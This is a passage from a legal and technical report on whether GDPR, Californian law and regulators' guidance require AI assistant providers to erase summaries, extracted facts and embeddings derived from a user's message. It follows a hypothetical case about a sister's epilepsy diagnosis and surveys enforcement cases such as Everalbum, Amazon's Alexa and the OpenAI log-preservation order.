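| The person withdraws consent, and no other lawful basis remains | Only if the provider relies on her consent | No, she never gave any |
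| The person objects, and the provider has no overriding grounds | Only if the provider relies on legitimate interests | Probably |
| The processing was unlawful | Possibly | Yes, unless an Article 9 exception applies |
| EU or national law requires deletion | Only in special cases | Only in special cases |
| An online service collected the data from a child | No | No |

The provider could tell Maria that it still needs her diagnosis to plan the Porto trip. This is unconvincing, because the purpose is to plan trips for her, and a memory she has asked the assistant to drop is hardly necessary for that. If the provider uses her memories for direct marketing, she can object without giving a reason, and it has to stop using them that way.

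Ana's clearest ground for erasure is unlawful processing. The provider had trouble finding any exception that allowed it to record her health data, and without one she can demand erasure before the Porto trip ends. If a court did find an exception, she could still object to the processing. The provider would then need compelling grounds for keeping the diagnosis, and saving Maria from retyping one sentence would not be enough.

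The Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the exceptions, which cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Each applies only as far as the processing is necessary for that purpose. If Maria were suing the provider over a botched booking, it could keep the messages about the booking as evidence, but using them to recommend hotels would not be necessary for the legal claim.

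The provider must erase the data "without undue delay". Under Article 12, it must also tell each sister within a month, by 20 June, what it has done. It can extend this deadline by two months if the requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within that month and mention the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. If Ana objects, she can require the provider to stop using the data while it considers her objection.

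### Finding and verifying Ana

Maria can prove who she is by logging in, but Ana has no account, and the provider may know her only as "Maria's sister Ana". If the provider searched every user's memories for "Ana" and "epilepsy", it would find several women and read a lot of other people's health data. Ana therefore has to identify Maria's account, for instance by giving the email address Maria uses for the assistant.

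Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller does not have to erase data if it can show that it cannot identify the person asking, unless that person provides enough information to identify them. For example, if Maria's sister asks for erasure and gives Maria's address, the provider can search Maria's account for memories about a sister.

The provider may ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing. A passport would be a poor choice because it would show that the writer is called Ana but not that she is Maria's sister. It would also give the provider more data about someone who is asking for erasure. In the Data Protection Commission's *Cross-border complaint*, a man had abandoned his registration on an accommodation-booking platform and asked for his data to be deleted. The platform demanded an identity document but deleted the account without one after the regulator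 intervened. The case ended in an amicable settlement, so it is not a ruling on when a controller may demand a document.

Details of the Lisbon trip or confirmation from Maria would be better evidence. But contacting Maria would tell her about the request, so the provider should ask Ana before doing so. Maria can confirm that Ana is her sister, but she has no veto over the deletion.

How much proof of identity is reasonable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an impostor gets one health fact deleted, Maria may have to mention it again. But if the provider tells an impostor that it has deleted the record of Ana's epilepsy, it has disclosed her diagnosis, perhaps to her employer. A sensible provider would delete the fact on fairly light evidence and reply that any health information about Maria's sister in that account is gone. Once it has no real doubt about Ana's identity, it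 owes her a fuller answer.

Maria could mention Ana's epilepsy again the next day, and the system could store it again. The provider could prevent this with a general rule against storing health information about users' relatives, which would work without any data about Ana. A blocklist entry reading "Ana, epilepsy" wouldn't solve the problem because it would itself contain the diagnosis.

### Telling the recipients

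The provider may have sent the diagnosis to others, such as a booking agent or the vendor that hosts its vector index. Article 19 requires the provider to tell each recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Ana asks who the recipients are, the provider has to tell her. To do either, it needs a record of which memories it sent to whom.

A vendor that acts as a processor has to follow the provider's instruction to delete. A hotel is usually a controller, so it has to assess its own reasons for keeping the data. It may need the booking for its accounts, but it probably doesn't need a note about epilepsy.

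If the provider has made the data public, for example on a web page with Maria's itinerary, it must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that Ana wants them to delete links to the data and copies of it.

### From the message to the memories written from it

Deleting Maria's message would leave the fact, the summary, the profile entry and their embeddings. Article 17 doesn't mention derived data, but it can be applied to them as follows:

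1. The right covers any personal data concerning the person, whether the controller received the data or created them.
2. A derived memory can be personal data concerning Ana.
3. At least one of the six grounds applies to that memory.
4. No exception applies to it.
5. The provider must therefore erase it without undue delay.

The wording of the GDPR supports the first premise. Article 20, on the right to take one's data to another service, covers only data the person "has provided to a controller". Article 17, on erasure, has no such limit. One of its grounds for erasure is that the data are no longer necessary for the purposes for which they were collected "or otherwise processed", which includes data the controller wrote itself. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice considered that an exam candidate might be entitled, after a certain time, to have both the answers and the examiner's comments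 erased.

A provider has more room to dispute whether a ground for erasure applies to each memory, since a harmless preference such as "Likes small museums" may outlast the chat it came from. It has much less room to dispute Ana's request. If it had no right to record her diagnosis, it also had no right to copy it into a summary, and deleting only the original doesn't fix that.

"Prefers hotels near hospitals" is the difficult case, because the line arguably relates to Ana only while the provider can connect it to the summary. The provider should therefore decide what Ana's request covers before it deletes anything. Otherwise, it could delete the summary first and then argue that the line no longer relates to Ana. Maria can have the line deleted in any case, since it is about her.

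### Reasons a provider might give for refusing

The summary is in Maria's own account, so it is not anonymous. If it were, the right to erasure would not apply to it.

The provider might also say that the summary contains Maria's data as well as Ana's. Article 15 limits the right to a copy of one's data where the copy would harm other people's rights, but Article 17 has no equivalent limit on erasure. Maria's interests still count if Ana's only ground for erasure is an objection, because the provider then has to weigh the interests involved. Usually, the provider can satisfy both sisters by rewriting the summary as "Planning Lisbon trip with sister".

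An Austrian decision described by the law firm Schoenherr weighs against deleting Maria's entire memory just because that is easier than rewriting one summary. Someone had asked a company to delete part of their data, but the company deleted everything and refused to restore the rest. The Austrian data protection authority ruled that people may ask for partial deletion and that the company had infringed the claimant's rights. A controller that considers partial deletion unfeasible has to say why within the deadline for a response, and the person and the authority must be able to check its reasons.

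The text of the GDPR makes no exception to the duty of erasure for disproportionate effort, though it does for the duties to tell recipients about an erasure (Article 19) and to inform people whose data came from someone else (Article 14). Article 12 lets a controller refuse or charge for "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests, but one request about one diagnosis doesn't become excessive because the provider has lost track of the copies. A provider could still appeal to proportionality as a general principle of EU law, and a court might take that seriously if removing a single vague phrase meant rebuilding a service for millions of people. The argument would be hard to make for a database that stores each memory as a separate record.

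Article 17 also has no exception for deletion that is technically impossible. Article 25 requires controllers to design systems that can protect people's rights, and a provider that never recorded which summaries came from which messages created the difficulty itself. A regulator might consider that difficulty when setting a fine or a deadline, but it wouldn't make storing the data lawful.

By contrast, Article 47 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets an organisation keep data that is technically difficult to delete, but the organisation must stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures. The assistant could therefore no longer retrieve Ana's diagnosis. The Chinese rule is more realistic for old systems, but it gives companies less reason to build ones that can delete data.

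### What counts as erasure

The GDPR doesn't define erasure. Destroying every copy qualifies, and in *Nowak* the Court treated erasing exam answers as destroying them. According to DORDA's *Austria*, the Austrian authority took a broader view of erasure on 5 December 2018, in a case about someone who had applied for insurance online and later wanted the application data deleted.

According to Wolf Theiss' *Austrian GDPR-tracker*, the company destroyed its contract offers and the customer's email address and phone number. It kept the customer record, including the gender and date of birth, but overwrote the name and address with those of "Max Mustermann", a German placeholder name like John Smith. The customer complained that this was only anonymisation.

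The authority rejected the complaint. It reasoned that the GDPR lists erasure and destruction as separate kinds of processing, so a controller can erase data without destroying them and may choose the method. But the data count as erased only if neither the controller nor anyone else can restore the link to the person "without disproportionate effort". The authority did not require the change to be completely irreversible.

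Ieviņa (2022) notes in *Erasure and Anonymisation of Personal Data* that many controllers would rather keep using data than delete them once they have served their purpose, which makes this method attractive. But it would rarely work for one user's agent memory. In the insurance case, the overwritten record was an empty customer relationship. If the assistant's provider changed the fact to "Maria's sister Erika has epilepsy", it would still be about Ana because it would remain in Maria's account. Wolf Theiss also advises that merely blocking targeted access is not enough. That would rule out marking a memory as deleted so that searches skip it while the text stays on disk. The firm adds that log files may still link supposedly anonymous data to a person. The EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation would require a closer look at the date of birth, since an exact date can help single someone out.

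Erasing data from backups is harder, because many systems can't remove one record without rewriting the whole file. The ICO accepts that data may stay in a backup until the next scheduled overwriting, provided the organisation puts it "beyond use" in the meantime and tells the person clearly what will happen. The ICO set out four conditions for putting data beyond use in older guidance, under the UK's previous data protection act. The organisation must not use the data to make any decision about the person, must not give anyone else access to it, must keep it secure, and must commit to deleting it permanently when that becomes possible.

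This is a regulator's practical accommodation that is not in the text of the GDPR, and it postpones deletion rather than replacing it. It also doesn't suit the live vector index, because the assistant searches that index whenever Maria asks something and the provider can delete a single record from it.

### California and data collected "from the consumer"

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives Maria a broader right in one respect, because she doesn't need a ground for her request, though exceptions apply. A business has 45 days to respond and can extend that once by another 45. Under the state's regulations, it may delete information by permanently erasing, de-identifying or aggregating it. It may delay deleting information from a backup until it next restores that system or uses it for certain purposes, such as a sale.

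But the right covers only personal information that the business "has collected from the consumer". The provider collected Ana's diagnosis from Maria, so the section as worded doesn't entitle Ana to have even the original message deleted. Virginia's privacy law extends to data "provided by or obtained about the consumer", which would fit Ana's case much better.

The word "from" may also leave inferences outside the deletion right. The Californian act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that the right to know what a business holds extends to inferences the business generated itself, but that right covers information collected "about" the consumer. Maria never told the assistant that she prefers hotels near hospitals, so a provider that reads the deletion right literally could keep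 that line.

It would have a weaker case for keeping the extracted fact or a summary that repeats the diagnosis. Both restate what Maria typed, so deleting her message while keeping either one would not delete the information. The same reasoning applies to an embedding of her message. An amendment in force since 2025 confirms that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. California's deletion right may therefore not cover guesses about Maria, but it should cover copies of what she said. The GDPR covers both.

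### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

In 2025, a US court barred OpenAI from deleting conversations that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations had joined the case. They wanted the conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws, and gave no assurance that it would keep the data. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user's request or a privacy law required deletion.

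Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider. The judge had earlier described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If such users deleted more chats than others, the remaining logs would understate the copying. District Judge Sidney Stein left the preservation order in place on 26 June and called this a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

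OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most business use of its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing anything. OpenAI moved the affected chats to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The order didn't mention saved memories. Someone in Maria's position could therefore have deleted both the chat about her sister's diagnosis and the memory written from it, and OpenAI would still have had the chat.

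The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed website domains, several of them Spanish or British, regardless of where the users were.

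The dispute over the logs continued:

- On 5 January 2026, the court upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that this sample excluded deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI says it complied.
- In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs and postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).
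- In July, the news organisations alleged that OpenAI had gone on deleting logs despite the order, including more than a million chosen for the sample of 20 million. They made the accusation in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026).
- In August, OpenAI replied that they were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

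Kennedys' *OpenAI and the cross-border data dilemma* treats the order as a new instance of an old conflict between US evidence rules and European data protection. Article 17's exception for legal obligations doesn't resolve the conflict, because it covers only obligations under EU or member state law. OpenAI told users that it was complying "because we must follow the law", but the exception doesn't cover a US court order.

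The exception for legal claims is more promising, since it isn't limited to claims in European courts. In 2018 guidelines on transferring data abroad, the EDPB accepted that a similarly worded exception may cover the exchange of evidence before a foreign civil trial. But keeping the data must be necessary for the claim, and a conversation about hotels and epilepsy is not evidence that ChatGPT copied a newspaper article.

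OpenAI could answer that it had to keep everything because it couldn't tell which chats were relevant. It told the court that it had no tool for searching its logs for the newspapers' content, but the July motion alleges that it had built and used such tools. If that is right, it also weakens a defence under the GDPR, because a company that can pick out the relevant chats has no need to keep the others. The legal-claims exception gives OpenAI a reasonable argument for keeping chats that might reproduce articles, but a weak one for keeping the rest of what European users deleted between May and September 2025.

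Article 48 allows a foreign judgment that requires a company to transfer or disclose personal data to be recognized or enforced in the EU only under an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The company may still have another legal ground for the transfer. The article therefore has more bearing on handing over European users' logs than on keeping them.

An order to preserve evidence also doesn't require an assistant to keep using it. If the provider of Maria's assistant received such an order, it could move her message to a sealed store for the court and delete Ana's diagnosis from the fact store, the summary and the vector index, unless the order covered those too.

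## What regulators have advised and enforced

Article 17 doesn't mention summaries or embeddings, so whether they must be erased with Maria's message depends in practice on the authorities that enforce the GDPR. In 2026, the Spanish and British authorities and a French advisory council each published a text on AI agents that discusses memory. The texts agree on many points, but none explains how to erase a summary. The orders closest to this problem, including one about photographs, are American.

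### How much weight the guidance carries

The AEPD's 71-page guide of February 2026, for organisations that use agents in their own work, is the most detailed of the three. It is advice, but the AEPD also enforces the GDPR in Spain, so a company would need a good reason to ignore it. The guide warns against accumulating safeguards without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre".

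The CIANum is only an advisory council, separate from France's data protection authority, the CNIL. At the end of its exploratory note of July 2026, the council concedes that nobody has yet solved the problem of protecting personal data in agents, and that its own proposals have yet to be shown to work as the technology changes.

The British text is the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of a report on agents. The ICO describes the report as "early thoughts", and according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the January 2026 report states that it is not guidance. A British company therefore could not rely on it as a statement of what the law requires.

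The EDPB has published nothing comparable on agents. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, covers data that companies collect from the internet to train models. Its draft on anonymisation, published the same day, helps determine whether a summary is personal data but doesn't explain how to delete one. The CIANum asks the EDPB to address agents next. The CIANum also expects the EDPB and the European Commission to publish joint guidelines by the end of 2026 on how the GDPR fits with the EU's AI Act.

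The Irish Data Protection Commission's September report on supervising AI has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on erasure or retention. The Commission's December statement on agents is about model training.

### Where agents strain the rules

The CIANum note describes a difficulty with each of the GDPR's principles. The last column below adds an example from Maria's assistant.

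| Principle | Difficulty with agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Agents do many tasks in different fields, so the extent of the processing is hard to pin down | The agent stores Ana's epilepsy for a hotel search and finds it again while filling in an insurance form |
| Lawful basis | The agent starts new operations that are hard to connect to the basis the controller chose | Maria asks for a booking, and the agent also builds a profile of her hotel preferences |
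| Minimisation | Agents can draw on emails, browsing history and files, and keep them to anticipate needs | The agent reads a year of emails to find one flight time |
| Accuracy | A model's errors can spread through the system without any alert | The model writes that Maria has epilepsy, and a booking agent copies the error |
| Transparency | The output of a language model is hard to explain | Maria can't tell why every suggested hotel is near a hospital |
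| Storage limitation | Scattered memories make it harder to control how long data stay | The travel agent's copy expires in June, but the booking agent's copy doesn't |

Neither the council nor the two regulators conclude that the GDPR is unsuited to agents, but they differ in how far they blame the technology. The AEPD insists that such problems come from how an organisation configures an agent and are not inherent in agents. If an agent replaces the employee who books trips and uses the same websites, the processing stays the same and may involve less data. The ICO likewise found that design choices, such as which databases an agent can open, affect how people exercise their rights. This argument is persuasive for storage and purposes, because an engineer can give every memory an expiry date and a label, but less so for accuracy, because no configuration stops a language model from making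 mistakes.

The British regulator objects most firmly to broad purposes. It warns that organisations may define their purposes widely enough to cover anything an agent might do, and says they should not give an agent information "just because it might be useful in the future". This is close to the argument against accepting "helping the user" as a purpose.

The people the ICO consulted disagreed about data minimisation. Many wanted users or organisations to choose in advance what an agent can see for a specific purpose. Some thought people might widen access gradually, once the agent had shown that it worked. Others preferred to give it more information from the start, because context makes an agent more useful. The ICO says compliant agents will need tools for managing access, comparable to the "least privilege" rule in computer security, which gives a program only the access it needs.

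It also covers cases like Ana's, in which an agent infers health data while pursuing an unrelated purpose. The organisation should assess in advance whether this could happen. If it could, the organisation must either have an Article 9 exception and tell people about the possibility, or restrict the agent's ability to make or use such inferences. For a travel assistant that cannot obtain Ana's consent, restriction is the only realistic option.

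### Separate memories and expiry dates

All three bodies favour limits on what one agent or task can reach. The AEPD distinguishes memory for the whole organisation, for one processing activity, for one case and for one user. A company could put everything in a single repository and let the agent decide what to use, or divide the memory down to a single user within a single case. The AEPD's guide leaves the choice to the controller but lists the dangers of a shared repository, where irrelevant information can influence a decision or reach an outside service. In its example, an agent that has stored a password a user supplied for one purpose should not be able to find it when a different task requires a login.

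It also recommends keeping a user's memory apart from the organisation's. In the hotel chain where Ana works, the agent may remember that a manager likes short handovers. That preference shouldn't affect how the agent applies the company's policy on night shifts.

The CIANum would give each agent its own isolated memory, with separate sessions for different processing activities. It also suggests comparing the agents' memories to keep them consistent and up to date, which works against this isolation because a program has to read all the stores to compare them. If the travel store contains Ana's diagnosis and the insurance store doesn't, a crude comparison would treat the gap as an inconsistency and copy the diagnosis into the insurance store. The provider could avoid this by comparing only facts that both stores already hold.

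The AEPD recommends strict retention periods that differ by category of data and by component. It also recommends software that removes unused or outdated entries, searches for passwords that are no longer needed, and requires users or administrators to clean up periodically. It says organisations should be able to switch off long-term memory by default, or let users switch it off, even for a single risky subtask. In a footnote, the AEPD distinguishes this from prompting the agent to ignore what it has stored, which leaves the record in place.

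The same list includes "information distillation", which helps only if the software then deletes the originals and keeps their deadline for the shorter version.

The French note proposes automatic expiry too, along with limits on the size of each memory, so that newer information replaces older. A size limit is a poor substitute for a deadline. If the store holds 500 entries and overwrites the oldest, and Maria adds ten a month, Ana's diagnosis stays for just over four years. Someone who adds a hundred a week would overwrite the same fact in five weeks, although the need for it might be the same.

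In October the Spanish authority also advised users to set clear limits for agents, grant no permanent authorisations and review an agent's memory and history, as Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports. This is sensible advice for Maria, but Ana has no history to review. The ICO places more responsibility on suppliers because it doubts that the public could maintain controls over an agent without help.

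### The deleted file

The AEPD requires an agent's memory to be designed from the start to support every right in the GDPR, including erasure and objection. This applies to the logs as well as the memory the agent works with. Outside processors may keep further copies in their own logs or agents' memories. A controller should have a catalogue of what the memory contains and be able to search the memory by content, delete entries and restrict their use.

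In the CIANum's example, a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent. The user can't easily check that the information is gone from all the agent's memories, and if it isn't, the agent may go on using it.

Suppose Ana sends Maria a letter from her neurologist, and Maria saves it in a folder that her assistant can read. The assistant extracts the diagnosis, and a week later Maria deletes the letter. The deletion may not count as an erasure request, because she hasn't asked the provider for anything. But it is good evidence that she no longer wants the assistant to use the letter, and storage limitation applies even without a request. In the safest design, the assistant would delete the memories that came only from the letter, or at least ask Maria about them when she deletes it.

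Either option depends on knowing which memories came from the letter. The AEPD recommends "data traceability", or lineage, which is a record of where data came from, who transformed them and when, and what they were used for. It lists the exercise of people's rights among the reasons for keeping this record. The French council wants users to be able to see which data, agents and outside services a task involved, and in what order.

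A record like this can become another copy of the data. The Spanish guide acknowledges that logs protect people by making an agent's actions auditable, but says they can also amount to "hyper-surveillance" of the agent's users. It recommends limiting what shared components record. If one language model serves both the travel agent and the insurance agent, the model's log should contain only the source and type of each request, and the content should go in a separate log for each activity. To erase Ana's diagnosis, the provider would then search the travel log rather than a central file of everyone's prompts.

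The ICO is more concerned with whether the information can be found. Its example is a lettings company whose agent judges a potential tenant on incorrect information. If a future agent can draw on a vast number of sources and make its own inferences, the original error and its effects may both be hard to find. The people the ICO consulted also expected that one mistake in an agent's memory would affect many decisions. Repairs might range from resetting the user's preferences to changing the model. A reset would suit someone who wants a fresh start, but it would be excessive for Maria, who wants the assistant to forget one thing about her sister.

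Nobody in this debate suggests letting the agent decide what to delete. The AEPD lists permanent deletion, along with payments and outgoing messages, among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. A provider could still use a language model to find vague references to Ana, then have a person or a fixed rule decide which to erase.

### What the guidance leaves out

| | AEPD | CIANum | ICO |
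|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | By activity, case and user | By agent and activity | By limiting the tools and databases an agent can open |
| Retention | Periods for each category and component | Expiry dates, size limits and replacement | The general duty of storage limitation |
| Erasure | Controllers must build it in, for logs too | Hard to carry out completely and traceably | Controllers must build it in |
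| Inferences | Memory must hold no more than necessary, including data that allow profiling | Agents deduce more and more about private life | New personal data, possibly sensitive |
| Summaries | A way to save space, and they must be accurate | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Embeddings | Vector databases are one way to store memory | Not discussed | Not discussed |

The Spanish guide comes closest to addressing summaries. It calls for stored context to be up to date and free of contradictions, both in long-term memory and in the summaries an agent writes during a task. But its chapters on memory and on people's rights don't explain how to delete summaries.

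The guidance applies people's rights to all personal data in the memory and makes no exception for text that the agent wrote, so it gives providers no basis for deleting only the message. But nobody has told providers whether they may edit a summary or must rewrite it from the remaining records, or how soon they must remove an entry from a vector index.

### How ordinary companies handle erasure

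Authorities have examined erasure in general much more closely. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), adopted on 10 February, draws on answers that 32 authorities collected from 764 controllers during 2025. Nine authorities opened new formal investigations or continued existing ones, but the report doesn't give separate counts. The other 23 started with fact-finding.

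The authorities rated overall compliance as "average". This rating is rough because each authority chose whom to contact and most of the evidence was self-reported by organisations. The authorities that conducted formal investigations each audited only three to nine organisations. Still, an assistant's provider could easily have the same problems the authorities found, and some are worse for a system that copies everything it reads.

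More than a dozen authorities saw difficulties with the exceptions to erasure. Some controllers assumed an exception applied without considering the individual request, and some reported extremely high rejection rates. If a controller needs time to decide, the EDPB suggests restricting the data in the meantime. In Ana's case, the assistant would stop retrieving her diagnosis on the day her letter arrives, even if the provider's lawyers need three weeks to answer.

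**Retention periods.** One controller couldn't work out which retention period applied to which activity, so it used the longest one for all. A provider that keeps every memory until the user closes the account does much the same thing. The Board recommends that controllers document their periods and gives the good example of a "data deletion matrix" that lists each type of data with its legal basis and deadline.

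**Backups.** Half of the responding authorities had concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for erasing data from backups on request and simply waited for them to be overwritten. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable, because its purpose is to restore data intact after an incident such as a ransomware attack. In that case, the controller should keep a list of erasure requests and reapply them to any system it restores. Otherwise, the provider could delete Ana's diagnosis in May, suffer a server failure in June and restore the diagnosis with the rest of the database. The list should contain record numbers, not the diagnosis itself.

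Some controllers had found other solutions. One replaced the deleted data in its backups with random characters. Another used a tool that, at the end of the retention period, moved a person's data to a separate system that employees couldn't access and erased it a month later. One authority found controllers that deleted backup data in stages over long periods, and said it was hard to tell whether this met the requirement to erase "without undue delay". The Board hasn't settled what that phrase means for backups, but it may issue guidance.

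Many controllers anonymise data instead of deleting it when someone asks for erasure, often to keep statistics. Others may do it because their systems make deletion difficult. Multiple authorities found that the results varied, and that some controllers only replaced names with codes or masked part of the record, which doesn't meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Large companies were not reliably better at anonymising, and some used weaker masking than mid-sized firms.

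None of the enforcement examples in the report concerns AI. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the two fines in the report were far smaller. The Dutch authority fined a company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no method for dealing with them. Finland's authority fined a private parking company €75,000 for offences that included keeping data too long, and a court reduced this to €70,000.

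A Maltese case that ended without a fine is more useful for Ana. A vehicle insurer had kept the data of someone who asked for a quotation but never took out a policy. The authority ordered the insurer to erase the data because no legislation required it to keep them. Ana's connection with the assistant's provider is even weaker, because she never asked it for anything.

People may have complained about agents even though there are no decisions on them. Erasure is the most frequent subject in the EDPB's register of final decisions in cross-border cases, with more than 500 decisions. But an authority may close a case without a sanction if the company deletes the data during the investigation, and Ireland's authority told the EDPB that it resolved most erasure complaints by amicable settlement. A provider that receives a regulator's letter about one user's memories has good reason to delete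 them quickly, which gives the user what they wanted but leaves the legal question unanswered.

### Amazon's transcripts and Everalbum's face embeddings

The United States has no general federal right to erasure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act when a company breaks its promises about deletion, and it enforces a law on data from children under 13. It has used these powers against two companies that kept material derived from data their users thought they had deleted.

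In May 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department sued Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa, which records and transcribes what people say to it. Amazon told users that they could delete their recordings, but according to the complaint, it did not delete the transcripts of children's speech from all its databases when parents asked. The complaint also accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely by default and failing to honour requests to delete location data. Amazon's reasons for keeping the recordings included improving its speech recognition.

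Amazon settled for $25 million and denied breaking the law. It had to delete inactive child accounts as well as certain recordings and location data. If people ask it to delete voice or location data, it may no longer use that data to create or improve data products. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya said that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law."

This is the closest any of the cases comes to Maria's situation, in which she deletes a message and text that software produced from it survives somewhere she can't see. But a transcript repeats what the person said, so the FTC didn't have to consider an inference as indirect as "prefers hotels near hospitals". Because Amazon settled, no court ruled on whether the law required it to delete the transcripts.

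The Everalbum settlement went further into derived data. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that could group pictures by the faces in them. The company told users that it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that Everalbum deleted none of these files until at least October 2019, and that it used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology, which it offered to business customers. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum misled many users about whether facial recognition was switched on.

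Under the order, which became final in 2021, Everalbum had to delete three kinds of material:

- the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts
- the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them
- any facial recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos

A face embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face. The order treats the embedding as separate from the photograph, so deleting the photograph was not enough. This helps answer a provider that regards its vector index as only technical infrastructure.

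The comparison is limited because a face embedding exists to recognise someone, while a text embedding only helps to find a passage. The company also had to delete face embeddings only where it lacked consent, even if the people concerned had kept their accounts. The FTC was punishing deception, so a company that had promised nothing about deletion might have avoided part of the case. In Europe, Ana can demand erasure whether or not the company has broken a promise.

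### Italy's decisions on chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against two chatbot providers. In March 2023, it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. That April, it set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to let people who had never used ChatGPT object to the use of their data for training, and have false statements about them corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI said that it could not yet correct such errors and offered deletion instead. The conditions were about what the model generates, but they gave rights to people in Ana's position, and the Garante did not accept a technical obstacle as a reason to do nothing.

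In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent enough, had failed to report a data breach to the regulator and had no proper age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. Even before the annulment, the decision gave little guidance on agent memory, because the investigation had begun almost a year before ChatGPT had a memory feature.

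People use Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka, partly because it remembers what they have told it about their lives. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked Replika in February 2023 and announced a €5 million fine in May 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice, and had no effective way of keeping out children. The Garante ordered Luka to bring its processing into line with the GDPR and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

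The decision did not order Luka to delete the chatbot's stored memories, so users have to request erasure themselves. The finding on legal basis could help them, because unlawful processing is one of the grounds for erasure in Article 17. A user could cite the decision and ask Luka to delete everything from that period, including the chatbot's inferences.

As of early December 2026, no European authority appears to have published a decision on whether a provider must delete an assistant's summaries, extracted facts or embeddings along with the conversation they came from. The American order on OpenAI's logs required the company to keep conversations that users had deleted.

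| Case | What the company kept or used | Rule applied | What it had to delete | Did the order reach derived content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (US, 2021) | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts, face embeddings and recognition models | Ban on deceptive practices | The photos and videos, embeddings made without consent, and the models | Yes, both embeddings and models |
| Amazon's Alexa (US, 2023) | Transcripts of deleted recordings, children's recordings and location data | Children's privacy law and ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Inactive child accounts, and certain recordings and location data | Partly: Amazon may not use deleted voice data to create or improve data products |
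| OpenAI (Italy, 2024; annulled 2026) | Personal data for training ChatGPT | GDPR rules on legal basis, transparency and breaches, among others | Nothing | No |
| Replika (Italy, 2025) | Users' conversations and account data | GDPR rules on legal basis and transparency, and on protecting children | Nothing specific, but Luka had to make its processing lawful | No |

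## Removing embeddings and backups from storage

When the provider grants Ana's request of 20 May, its software sends the vector database a command to delete the embedding of "Maria's sister Ana has epilepsy". The database confirms the deletion almost at once, and searches no longer return the memory. However, many databases only mark the embedding as deleted so that searches skip it, and leave it on disk. This is known as soft deletion.

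### Why an index keeps deleted embeddings

In a large collection, comparing a query with every stored embedding would be slow. Most vector databases therefore use an index called HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), which links each embedding to a limited number of similar ones. The links form several layers. The bottom layer contains every embedding, and each higher layer contains fewer. A search works as follows:

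1. The software starts at an embedding in the top layer.
2. It compares the query with that embedding's neighbours and moves to the closest one.
3. When no neighbour is closer, it drops to the layer below and continues from there.
4. In the bottom layer, it collects the closest embeddings it can find.

Searches therefore also use each embedding to reach others. The one about Ana's epilepsy might connect Maria's memories of hospitals with those of her family. If the software removed it along with its links, a search that began with the hospital memories might no longer reach the family ones.

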